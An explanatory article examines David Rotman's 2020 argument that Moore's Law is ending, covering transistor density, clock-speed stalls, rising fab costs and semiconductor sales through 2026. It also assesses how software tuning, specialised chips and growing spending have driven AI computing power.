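# David Rotman's "We're not prepared for the end of Moore's Law"

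## The article and its argument

"We're not prepared for the end of Moore's Law" is an article by the journalist David Rotman about the slowing improvement of computer chips. MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it on 24 February 2020. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often also use the name for the falling cost and rising speed that came with the doubling. Rotman argues that this improvement drove economic growth and made recent artificial intelligence (AI) possible, but that it is failing and governments are not funding the research that could lead to a replacement.

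Rotman writes about economics as much as about technology. MIT Technology Review's biography page, *David Rotman*, describes him as a science and business journalist who joined the magazine in January 1998 to cover nanotechnology and was its editor from 2005 to 2018. He was editor at large when the article came out, according to his author page there, whose newest entry dates from March 2020. In the year before the article, he had written about taxing robots, ageing populations and the economic case for the Green New Deal.

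The magazine had already reported in 2016 that Intel was introducing new manufacturing technology more slowly, and that chipmakers expected shrinking transistors further to become too expensive within five years. Rotman's article differs from that coverage mainly in its focus on how the slowdown affects the wider economy and who will pay for whatever comes next.

### Transistors, chips and processors

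A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Companies make chips in factories called fabs and introduce new manufacturing technology in generations called nodes. Each node is named after a length, such as 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and fits more transistors into the same area than the one before.

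Most computers rely on a central processing unit (CPU), a universal processor that runs any kind of program reasonably well. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a specialised processor that does a narrower set of calculations much faster. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) compare a typical CPU and GPU. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the CPU's speed, but the GPU does roughly a hundred times as many calculations in parallel per cycle, so it does about thirty times as many per second. It can also move five to ten times as much data to and from memory, though each request takes longer. A GPU is therefore much faster when a job splits into many predictable calculations, and slower when little of the job can run in parallel. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, splits into such calculations very well.

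### What Moore forecast

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975.

The reasoning in Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, is about money. A simple circuit costs about the same to make and package however many components it carries, so doubling the components nearly halves the cost of each. But every added component is another chance of a flaw, and a flaw can ruin the whole chip. Past a certain size manufacturers throw away so many chips that the cost per component starts to rise again. If a chip costs *C* to make, carries *n* components and works with probability *y*(*n*), then

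cost per working component = *C* / (*n* × *y*(*n*)).

Suppose that *C* is fixed and each component has the same small, independent chance *p* of a fatal flaw. Then *y*(*n*) = (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the cost per component is lowest when *n* is about 1/*p*. Moore put the cheapest size in 1965 at 50 components, which in this simplified model implies that about one component in 50 has a fatal flaw. He expected the cheapest size to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

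In Moore's original statement, this cheapest size doubled every year. Sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536, so he forecast 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

Rotman repeats Moore's point that components get cheaper as more are put on a chip, but leaves out the minimum in Moore's cost curve, past which adding more raises the cost of each one. The omission isn't serious, but including the minimum would have helped his case, because adding transistors never made them cheaper by itself. Chipmakers had to keep moving the minimum to higher component counts. In 1965 Moore thought they could raise the share of working chips without fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." Rotman worries in 2020 that engineering effort will no longer be enough.

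Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, examined which causes of the trend would last. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he broke down a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for chip area or line width to stop improving at the old pace, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. A 640-fold gain over 16 years is a doubling about every 21 months, which helps explain why he expected the pace to slow to roughly a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

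The Computer History Museum gives a slightly different account, linking the revision to newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore himself attributed the change to cleverness running out. The two-year version lasted, and the museum credits the name "Moore's Law" to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology.

### Why the forecast held for so long

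Rotman argues that Moore's forecast, a line through five points, held for so long because the industry decided to make it come true. Companies, governments and university researchers put money and time into keeping to the schedule, which turned the forecast into a self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase that also appears in the museum's history. Thompson and Spanuth describe an industry body, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, that coordinated the improvements needed to stay on schedule.

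Mollick (2006) cites a description of Moore's Law as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a fast-changing field, but finds such praise hard to reconcile with the law's actual performance, since Moore changed the rate after only ten years. Still, Rotman's argument needs an implication of the self-fulfilling account. If money and coordination sustained the trend, it can fail for economic reasons before further progress becomes physically impossible.

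The article's economic argument draws on the idea of a general purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, define this as a technology that many industries use, that has room to keep improving, and whose improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Their historical examples are the steam engine and the electric motor, and they suggest semiconductors and computers as the modern example.

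Thompson and Spanuth describe the resulting cycle, in which early buyers pay for improvements, the better product attracts more buyers, and the new buyers pay for the next round. This cycle runs down fairly soon for most products, but it continued for decades for universal processors, which went from a few military and space uses to more than two billion personal computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new fabs over about ten years. The cycle can also run backwards, with slower improvement attracting fewer buyers and so leaving less money for further improvement.

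### The argument in five premises

Rotman wrote a magazine feature and did not number his steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Cheap general-purpose chips drove economic growth and made recent AI possible.
2. Reliable gains from those chips are over.
3. Better software and specialised chips can still speed up computing, but they help some users and leave others behind.
4. A true successor needs years of research that firms have little reason to fund.
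5. Governments therefore need to invest now, and they are not doing it.

Rotman argues that reliable gains are over, which is a weaker claim than the headline and easier to defend. He allows that chipmakers may manage a few more generations, but denies that everyone else can plan on faster, cheaper chips arriving every couple of years, as they did for decades. A long run of cheap improvement in ordinary processors would refute this, but one impressive new node would not.

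The obvious reply to Rotman's argument is that better software and specialised chips can make up for what miniaturisation no longer delivers, so nobody needs to panic about a successor. Rotman accepts that these gains are real but objects that they fall unevenly. His case depends heavily on this objection, since a reader who thinks specialised chips will serve most of the computing that matters can accept everything he says about transistors and still not share his alarm.

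Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had given a general reason decades earlier why firms would not fund the successor themselves. Much of the benefit of a general purpose technology goes to the industries that use it, and when inventor and user deal with each other only as buyer and seller, the result is "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. This supports some kind of coordination, such as public funding, but does not show how much to spend or on which technology. The complaint that governments are failing to invest describes budgets in early 2020, so later spending could make it out of date without weakening the rest of the argument.

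### The four people interviewed

Charles Leiserson, a professor of computer science at MIT, is Rotman's main source for the claim that Moore's Law has ended. MIT lists him as a former associate director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and head of a research group there. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Charles E. Leiserson*, his speciality is performance engineering, or rewriting software so that it runs faster on the same hardware. He therefore also supports the claim that better software can recover some of the lost speed.

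Rotman draws on Neil Thompson for the economics of who gains and who loses. A 2019 biography in ISC High Performance's *Contributor Index* lists Thompson as a research scientist at CSAIL with a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in economics, computer science and statistics. The worry that computing will split into a fast lane and a slow lane comes from his paper with Svenja Spanuth, which had not yet come out in its final form when Rotman wrote.

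Rotman cites Erica Fuchs, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, on research funding. Fuchs trained in materials science and studies how new technologies get from the laboratory into manufacture. She supports both the claim that a successor needs long research and the call for public investment. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fuchs Appointed to National Semiconductor Technology Center Board*, in 2023 she joined the first board of a national chip research centre that grew out of the 2022 US CHIPS and Science Act.

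Jim Keller, then the senior vice president in charge of Intel's Silicon Engineering Group, is the one dissenter. He told Rotman that Intel could keep the doubling going for another ten years. He disputes only the claim that the gains are over, and takes no side in the article on who should pay for research. *Jim Keller Resigns from Intel, Effective Immediately* (Cutress, 2020) lists his earlier successes at Tesla, AMD and Apple. Intel (2020) announced his resignation, for personal reasons, on 11 June, less than four months after Rotman's article appeared. Keller now runs Tenstorrent, a Toronto company that sells AI chips and computers as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in October 2026.

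Three against one somewhat overstates the balance of opinion, because Leiserson and Thompson work together in one laboratory at the university that owns the magazine, so they are not really independent. Everyone interviewed also has a stake in the answer. Performance engineering matters more if chips stop improving, and Keller's job at Intel was to keep them improving. None of this makes any of them wrong, but settling whether Moore's Law has ended requires the manufacturing record rather than interviews.

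### What Rotman says about AI

AI takes up less of the article than a reader in 2026 might expect. Rotman credits Moore's Law with the AI breakthroughs of the time, because cheap computing let machine-learning programs process enormous amounts of data. AI is also well suited to specialised chips, and Thompson and Spanuth use deep learning as their standard example of an application in the fast lane.

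Rotman does not forecast that AI progress will stall soon. The closest thing to a date comes from Fuchs, who says that the need for a successor may arrive in "10 years or 30 years", which means between 2030 and 2050, counting from 2020. Her range is wide because nobody knows how much more existing chips can be improved, but the case for starting early does not depend on narrowing it. Thompson and Spanuth reported that experts think a quantum computer broad enough to replace ordinary ones is at least a decade away, and that other candidates would probably need far more funding to reach the market. If the research takes that long, waiting to start until existing chips have visibly stopped improving would mean starting ten years late.

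## Whether Moore's Law has ended

People use the name Moore's Law for at least four trends, which did not all slow down at the same time. They include transistor density (the number of transistors per unit of chip area), the cost of making each transistor, the speed at which a single processor runs one program's instructions, and the amount of computing a buyer gets per dollar. For decades smaller transistors improved all four together, so it rarely mattered which one people meant. The distinction became important around 2005, when the speed of single processors nearly stopped improving while density kept rising. Density was still rising in 2026, though more slowly than before.

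### Density and cost per transistor

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects density and cost with an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost / area of working silicon) × (area of silicon / transistor).

Each new node traditionally made the smallest features on a chip 30% narrower, which cut the area of each transistor by about half (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose with each node but fell whenever the industry moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which chipmakers print many chips at once, so over the long run it stayed nearly flat. The cost per transistor therefore fell by about half with each node, or about 21% a year if nodes arrived every three years and almost 30% if they arrived every two.

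The two-year cycle for new manufacturing nodes began later than most discussions of Moore's Law suggest. Flamm finds that the industry introduced a node about every three years until the mid-1990s, when it began to coordinate a faster schedule, and that the two-year cycle ended in 2014. During the three-year cycle, transistor counts grew faster than new nodes alone would explain, because chips also got larger and designers packed circuits more tightly.

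By 2014 the forces lowering the cost per transistor had weakened too. The industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002. Intel expected another move at its 22-nanometre node in 2012, but it never happened. Intel's figures imply that the average area per transistor fell by 38% per node between the 130- and 22-nanometre generations, instead of 50%, mainly because the wiring had become more complex. With a 50% shrink, processing cost per area can double before transistors stop getting cheaper, but with a 38% shrink it can rise by only 61%.

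The margin is now much thinner. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest firm making chips to other companies' designs, advertised that its 2-nanometre node, which entered volume production in late 2025, would be at least 15% denser than its 3-nanometre node. If the gain is 15%, a 15% rise in processing cost per area would cancel the saving. TSMC does not publish those costs, so it is hard to say whether leading-edge transistors are still getting cheaper, but they can't be getting cheaper at close to the old rate unless processing costs are falling steeply.

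### Why clock speeds stalled

Smaller transistors used to make chips faster as well as denser. The reason was Dennard scaling, a rule that, according to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, Robert Dennard at IBM formulated in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch at a given voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by 30% as well. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and *V*² to 0.49, while the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast. Multiplying these gives 0.49, so each transistor uses half the power in half the area. The chip runs 43% faster and gives off no more heat per square millimetre.

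This worked only while the voltage kept falling. At very low voltages a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current even when idle. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Because the transistor now takes up half the area, the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. If the clock speed also stays fixed, heat per square millimetre still rises by 43%.

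Chipmakers ran into this limit in 2004 and 2005. In an interview, *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022), Neil Thompson said that chips ran at about 3 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second) then and still did in 2022. Some desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, a small gain for two decades of further miniaturisation. Designers used the extra transistors for more on-chip memory and more processor cores, which help only programs that can use them. By one measure Thompson cites, annual performance improvement fell from 52% at its peak to 3.5%, which lengthens the time performance takes to double from 20 months to 20 years.

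Performance per dollar also improved more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth report that it rose 48% a year at the peak but 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Over a decade, that is the difference between a 50-fold gain and roughly double. The evidence from prices is less clear than the evidence from clock speeds, though. Flamm also finds that price declines slowed, but discusses contrary evidence for Intel's processors and reasons why their prices might behave differently from those of other chips. A dominant seller such as Intel doesn't have to lower its prices when its costs fall.

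Rotman's claim that reliable gains are over is strongest for ordinary CPUs running ordinary programs, where the fastest gains had ended about 15 years before his article. The claim is weaker for chips such as GPUs, which can use extra transistors to do more work in parallel without a faster clock.

### Leiserson's case and Keller's reply

Leiserson claimed that Moore's Law had ended, based on chip density. Intel delivered its 10-nanometre chips in 2019, five years after its 14-nanometre ones. He argued that Moore's Law had always been about the rate of progress, and that the industry was no longer keeping to that rate.

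Intel's delay had built up gradually. Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, had already said that the last two transitions put the company's pace "closer to two-and-a-half years than two", TechCentral reported. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) describes Intel replacing the 10-nanometre processor planned for 2016 with another 14-nanometre one. By the time Flamm wrote, Intel expected 10-nanometre chips no earlier than late 2018 and had given up "tick-tock", its practice of alternating a new node one year with a new processor design the next.

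This evidence concerns only one company. While Intel was stuck, TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre node in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025. Node names are not comparable between companies, and Flamm notes that people in the industry considered TSMC's 2017 "10-nanometre" process only about half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre one. Even so, TSMC did much better than many people expected. Thompson and Spanuth cite a Gartner forecast that 5-nanometre chips would be in production at scale by 2026, and TSMC did so six years early. Leiserson was right that Intel had fallen behind the old schedule, but the rest of the industry slowed later and less abruptly.

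Keller replied that he had been hearing about the end of Moore's Law his whole career and had decided not to worry about it. In his view, progress depends on more than a hundred variables, so engineers who run out of room on one can work on another. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that although the law will end eventually, past false alarms are a reason to distrust a new one that comes without better evidence. This is a fair caution about density, but it is less reassuring about speed, where the alarm turned out to be correct.

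Keller also offered Rotman a calculation. Start with 65 billion transistors and double them every two years for ten years:

65 billion × 2⁵ = 65 billion × 32 ≈ 2 trillion.

He treated this as roughly a 30-fold gain in performance, which is doubtful for a CPU because more transistors no longer meant more speed after Dennard scaling ended. The transistor count is easier to check. December 2026 is about 6.8 years after the article, or 3.4 doublings, so a chip on Keller's path should now have roughly 680 billion transistors.

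| What counts as the chip | Example | Transistors | Share of 680 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | One of the two main dies in Nvidia's Rubin (2026) | At most 168 billion | About a quarter |
| Several dies in one package | Nvidia's Rubin (2026) | 336 billion | About half |
| A whole wafer | Cerebras's WSE-3 (2024) | 4 trillion | About six times |

A die is a single piece of silicon. The machines that print circuits can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits how large an ordinary die can be. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) put individual chips of the mid-2020s at some 100 billion transistors, and each die in Nvidia's Blackwell, the 2024 predecessor of Rubin, has 104 billion. A die near the size limit can gain many more transistors only if they are packed more densely, so this row is the best test of Keller's calculation.

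A package can avoid the limit by joining several dies with short, dense wiring. This is useful, but doubling the silicon does not make each transistor smaller or cheaper, and sending data between dies takes more energy than keeping it on one.

Cerebras goes further and leaves nearly a whole wafer in one piece. Its chip covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the area of the largest ordinary die. But it has some 87 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than the 121 million or more on a Blackwell die launched the same year. Cerebras's first version had 1.2 trillion transistors in 2019, so by this count the industry had passed Keller's figure for 2026 before he gave it.

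A better comparison is with Nvidia's large chip of 2020, the A100, which had 54 billion transistors on one die close to the size limit. Each of Rubin's dies has at most about three times as many, which means the number per die doubled every four years or a little under. The number per package has grown sixfold, doubling about every two and a half years. Keller's optimism holds up fairly well if packages count. But his calculation assumed that density would double every two years, and it has grown more slowly than that.

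Keller was also speaking for Intel, which did worse. In July 2020, a month after he left, the company announced that its next node was late too. It began selling processors made on that node, by then renamed Intel 4, in December 2023, more than four years after its 10-nanometre chips. Intel had therefore produced two full generations in the nine years after 2014, while the old pace would have produced four. It has since sped up, and its next major node, 18A, reached production in 2025.

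### Eighteen times the research

Rotman also draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind each doubling under Moore's Law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort using the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. It divides the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. It assumes that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. Research productivity is output growth divided by research effort. If growth stays the same while effort rises 18-fold, productivity must fall 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

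The size of the increase depends on which R&D spending is counted. By the end of the period, Intel made much more than transistor technology, and the share of its patents in semiconductors had fallen from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues used patents like these to count only the relevant part of each company's R&D, the increase fell to eightfold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Counting only Intel gave 347-fold, and adding its rival AMD gave 352-fold, but these two figures reflect the growth of the companies more than the difficulty of the problem. Intel was a young firm in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's R&D. The range from 8 to 26 is more informative, and any number in it supports Rotman's point that continued progress took ever more money.

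The study does not show that Moore's Law had ended or was about to. Its authors assumed steady growth instead of testing for a slowdown, and their data stop in 2014, the year Flamm gives for the end of the two-year cycle. They note that any slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger. They also measure progress in percentages, although a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than one in 1971. At their assumed rate, the count on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the period, so research effort per added transistor fell enormously. They say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

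The calculation also does not show why productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the rapid expansion of research might itself be responsible, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If so, a slower schedule would need less research each year, and the 18-fold figure partly reflects the industry's choice to keep to a demanding schedule.

### Paying for new fabs

Companies can bear rising costs if their sales rise as quickly, but Thompson and Spanuth argued that chipmakers' sales did not. The cost of a leading-edge fab, including the development of new processes, grew by 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, while the chip market grew by 5% a year between 1996 and 2016. At those rates, the cost of a fab relative to the industry's sales doubles about every nine and a half years.

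For a while, the remaining companies could offset rising costs by taking over the customers of those that dropped out. The number of manufacturers with leading-edge fabs fell from 25 in 2002 or 2003 to four by the mid-2010s. If they had all been the same size, each remaining company's market share would have grown by about 14% a year, which together with market growth would have more than covered the rising costs. But Intel already had a dominant share, so it gained much less from others leaving. Its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to over 100% in a decade. GlobalFoundries then gave up on the next node, leaving Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

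Consolidation can't continue once only one company is left. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if trends continued, the industry would reach that point between 2026 and 2032, when building one fab for each new node would take the entire industry's revenue for a year. They meant this as proof that the trends had to break, and thought chipmakers would be forced to introduce new nodes much more slowly.

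The first year of their window is nearly over, and the same three companies are still making leading-edge chips, with help from government subsidies. Fabs have not become cheaper. Thompson and Spanuth cite an industry estimate of $7 billion for a next-generation fab in 2017. At 13% annual growth, that would reach about $21 billion by 2026, but Thompson was already quoting $20 billion to $22 billion in 2022. The comparison is rough because fabs differ in size, but it gives no sign that cost growth has slowed.

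The assumption about sales turned out to be wrong. Thompson and Spanuth put the industry's revenue at $343 billion in 2016. *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), from the industry's statistics body, WSTS, reports sales of $795.6 billion for 2025, up 26%. That implies sales of about $630 billion in 2024, and so average growth of roughly 8% a year since 2016, which is above 5% but well below the 13% Thompson and Spanuth give for fab costs. Sales then grew much faster. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports $517.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 50% more than in all of 2016. The latest WSTS forecast for 2026 is $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). If it is right, sales will have grown faster than that 13%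 over the decade, averaging about 18% a year.

AI is the main reason for the boom. Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, and WSTS attributes most of the latest increase in its forecast to demand for memory in AI systems. But total chip sales overstate the boom for companies that build the most advanced processors, because WSTS expects nearly four-fifths of the industry's growth this year to come from memory. It forecasts that memory sales will rise by 345% to more than $1 trillion. Gartner says that much of the growth in memory sales comes from higher prices. Buyers are therefore paying more for each unit of memory, whereas Moore's Law led them to expect to pay less, but the higher prices reflect a shortage and are little evidence of how manufacturing costs have changed.

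Leaving memory out gives a fairer test. Gartner forecasts that other chip sales will grow by 21.9% in 2026, to $718 billion. Memory brought in about $77 billion in 2016, so on the WSTS numbers, sales of everything else will have grown by about 11% a year over the decade. That is more than twice the earlier growth rate of 5%, but slightly below the 13% a year at which fab costs were rising. Because of AI demand, the assumption behind the single-maker projection clearly no longer holds, but that demand may not have solved the underlying cost problem, particularly if the last two years turn out to be a peak.

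Chipmakers are spending some of the new money on capacity. In July, SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, forecast that equipment sales would rise 23.2% this year to $165.9 billion. Third-quarter equipment billings were up 45% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). But for now, revenue is growing faster than the industry can invest it. The July forecast is only about 9% of the chip sales now expected for 2026, whereas equipment sales were about 17% of chip sales in 2025.

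Little of this growth comes from the universal processors at the centre of Rotman's argument. WSTS figures for 2025 show sales growing by 8% in the category that includes microprocessors and by 39% in logic chips, which include most AI processors. CPUs can still use the nodes that AI customers pay for, but Thompson and Spanuth expected the last gains from miniaturisation to cost extra and to go mainly to important commercial applications that could afford them.

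## Software, specialised chips and the growth of AI computing

Rotman's third premise is that better software and specialised chips can still speed up computing, but only for some users. His example of better software is an experiment by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), published that June in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They cut a program's running time from about seven hours to 0.41 seconds on the same computer.

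### Seven hours to 0.41 seconds

The program multiplied two matrices, or grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Each of the roughly 17 million entries in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 137 billion operations in all. The researchers started with a simple Python program and improved it in six steps.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
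|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8× | 11× |
| C | 543 | 4.4× | 47× |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8× | 366× |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4× | 6,727× |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 1.10 | 3.5× | 23,224× |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 2.7× | 62,806× |

Python is slow because the computer interprets the program while running it. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand, and Java falls in between. Parallel loops spread the work across the machine's 18 cores. The largest gain came from cutting the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the chip's memory, so the cores spent less time waiting for data. Vector instructions then applied one operation to several numbers at once.

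The gain from each step depends partly on the order of the steps. Course slides from FastCode describe another run of the same exercise, which fixes other inefficiencies before using all the cores. In that run, parallel loops give an 18-fold gain instead of 7.8-fold.

The final program ran at about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further rewriting could make it at most two and a half times faster unless someone found a way to do less arithmetic. Limits like this are one reason to expect diminishing returns. Smaller transistors used to speed up everybody's programs without any rewriting, but Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". A program whose steps must run one after another, for example, gets little benefit from 18 cores. And according to MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have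 to get smarter*, a company may not know how much it will gain until its engineers have done much of the work.

The total gain of almost 63,000-fold is a poor guide to ordinary programs, because most people who multiply large matrices use libraries that specialists have already tuned instead of writing their own loops in Python. But programmers often save time by adapting code written for a broader task, and the resulting waste can build up. MIT CSAIL gives the example of twenty layers of such code, each 80% as efficient as custom code. Since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012, the result runs roughly 90 times slower than it could. Removing this waste most benefits companies that run the same code on huge numbers of machines, such as Google and Amazon.

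AI developers have already made most of these gains. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and developers run them on tuned libraries and on chips designed for that operation. The remaining gains are much smaller. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. The change made that piece of code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. A 1% reduction is useful at Google's scale, but it can't replace regular improvements in hardware.

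### When a specialised chip pays off

A specialised chip can offer a much larger gain, but it requires upfront spending on design. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of bringing a leading-edge specialised chip to manufacture at about $80 million in 2018, or $30 million with older technology. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, they model when a buyer should pay for one instead of buying universal processors and upgrading them.

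Suppose the higher price of the specialised chip would pay for *T* years of universal processors. During that time the specialised chip stays the same, while the universal processors improve at a continuous rate *r*. If the specialised chip starts out *s* times as fast, it does more work over the whole period when

*s* > (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the universal processors, relative to their starting speed. Over five years it is 3.1 if they improve by 48% a year, and 1.2 if they improve by 8%. A specialised chip that starts out twice as fast is therefore the worse choice in the first case and the better choice in the second. Making more of the specialised chips also helps, because it spreads the design cost over more units and so shortens *T*.

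When general-purpose chips improve at their old peak rate of 48% a year, a specialised chip 100 times as fast pays off only if about 83,000 are made. At the later rate of 8%, 15,000 are enough. For a specialised chip only twice as fast, the threshold falls from about 1,000,000 to 81,000. The slowdown therefore makes the biggest difference to specialised chips with a modest speed advantage, which had almost no chance of paying off before.

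An earlier version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* compares computers with electric motors. About a century ago, Hamilton-Beach sold a universal "home motor" that could power several household appliances. If motors had kept getting much better for the money, one standard design might have taken over. But they improved too slowly, and manufacturers now put a different motor in each appliance.

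Thompson and Spanuth expect three groups to stay on universal processors:

- Users whose calculations gain little from special hardware. Databases are an important example.
- Users with too little demand to cover the design cost, such as scientists doing rare calculations, or anyone whose calculations change quickly.
- Small users who have enough demand between them but can't organise a joint purchase.

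Cloud companies can help the small users by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out, as Google and Amazon now do with their own AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *AI chips* that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That single quarter's total is close to the million that would justify a chip only twice as fast as a universal processor, even if universal processors were still improving at their old peak rate. The comparison is rough because design costs have risen since 2018, but it suggests that the size of the AI market now matters more for these chips than the slowdown in CPUs. Renting helps much less when a scientist's calculations look nothing like AI, because cloud companies have little reason to build the chip that scientist needs.

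### Where AI's computing power came from

AI is the best test of how much the fast lane can offer. Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, is the product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown for the largest models since 2018.

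| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 33% |
| Peak performance per chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| Utilisation | About 1.1× | Left out of the shares |

Roughly a quarter of the growth in AI computing came from better chips, and most of the rest from using more chips for longer. These shares are calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply. They exclude utilisation, which has data for only 22 models and would account for about 7% if included.

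Performance that grows 1.41 times a year doubles almost exactly every two years. AI chips have kept improving at the old pace even though the number of transistors per die has grown more slowly. Designers can join several dies in one package, calculate with less precise numbers and devote more of the chip to matrix multiplication. These chips also cost more, so the price of a given amount of computing is a better test than performance per chip of whether AI has avoided the slowdown.

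Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar spent on them rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. This is about the same as the peak rate for universal processors. But three years is a short period, and there was little improvement until mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips began to replace the previous generation. The estimate also relies on theoretical peak performance and counts Google's and Amazon's chips at cost, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. A separate Epoch AI analysis uses a slower rate of 35% a year, which is still far above the 8% to which universal processors had slowed.

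Spending grew much faster still. Total quarterly sales of the chips in Epoch AI's data rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold each quarter grew about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of that increase.

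Growth has since remained well above the Moore's Law rate of a doubling every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If performance per chip grows 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips sold must grow about 1.8-fold a year to reach 2.5-fold overall.

These figures may understate what better chips contribute to running models, rather than training them. Running an AI agent depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, which a count of calculations does not measure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

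Longer training runs, meanwhile, can't keep contributing a third of the growth. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but it means committing to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. The effective compute from a run lasting *L* years is then proportional to

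*L* × 4.05^(−*L*),

which is highest when *L* = 1/ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected the longest runs to reach roughly this limit around 2027. After that, developers will have to buy chips even faster if they want training compute to grow at the same rate.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer calculations. Epoch AI estimates that this efficiency improves threefold a year, which would mean that algorithms have contributed more than better chips have. Better algorithms also seem to offer a way around the slowdown in Moore's Law, since developers can introduce them without building a new chip factory.

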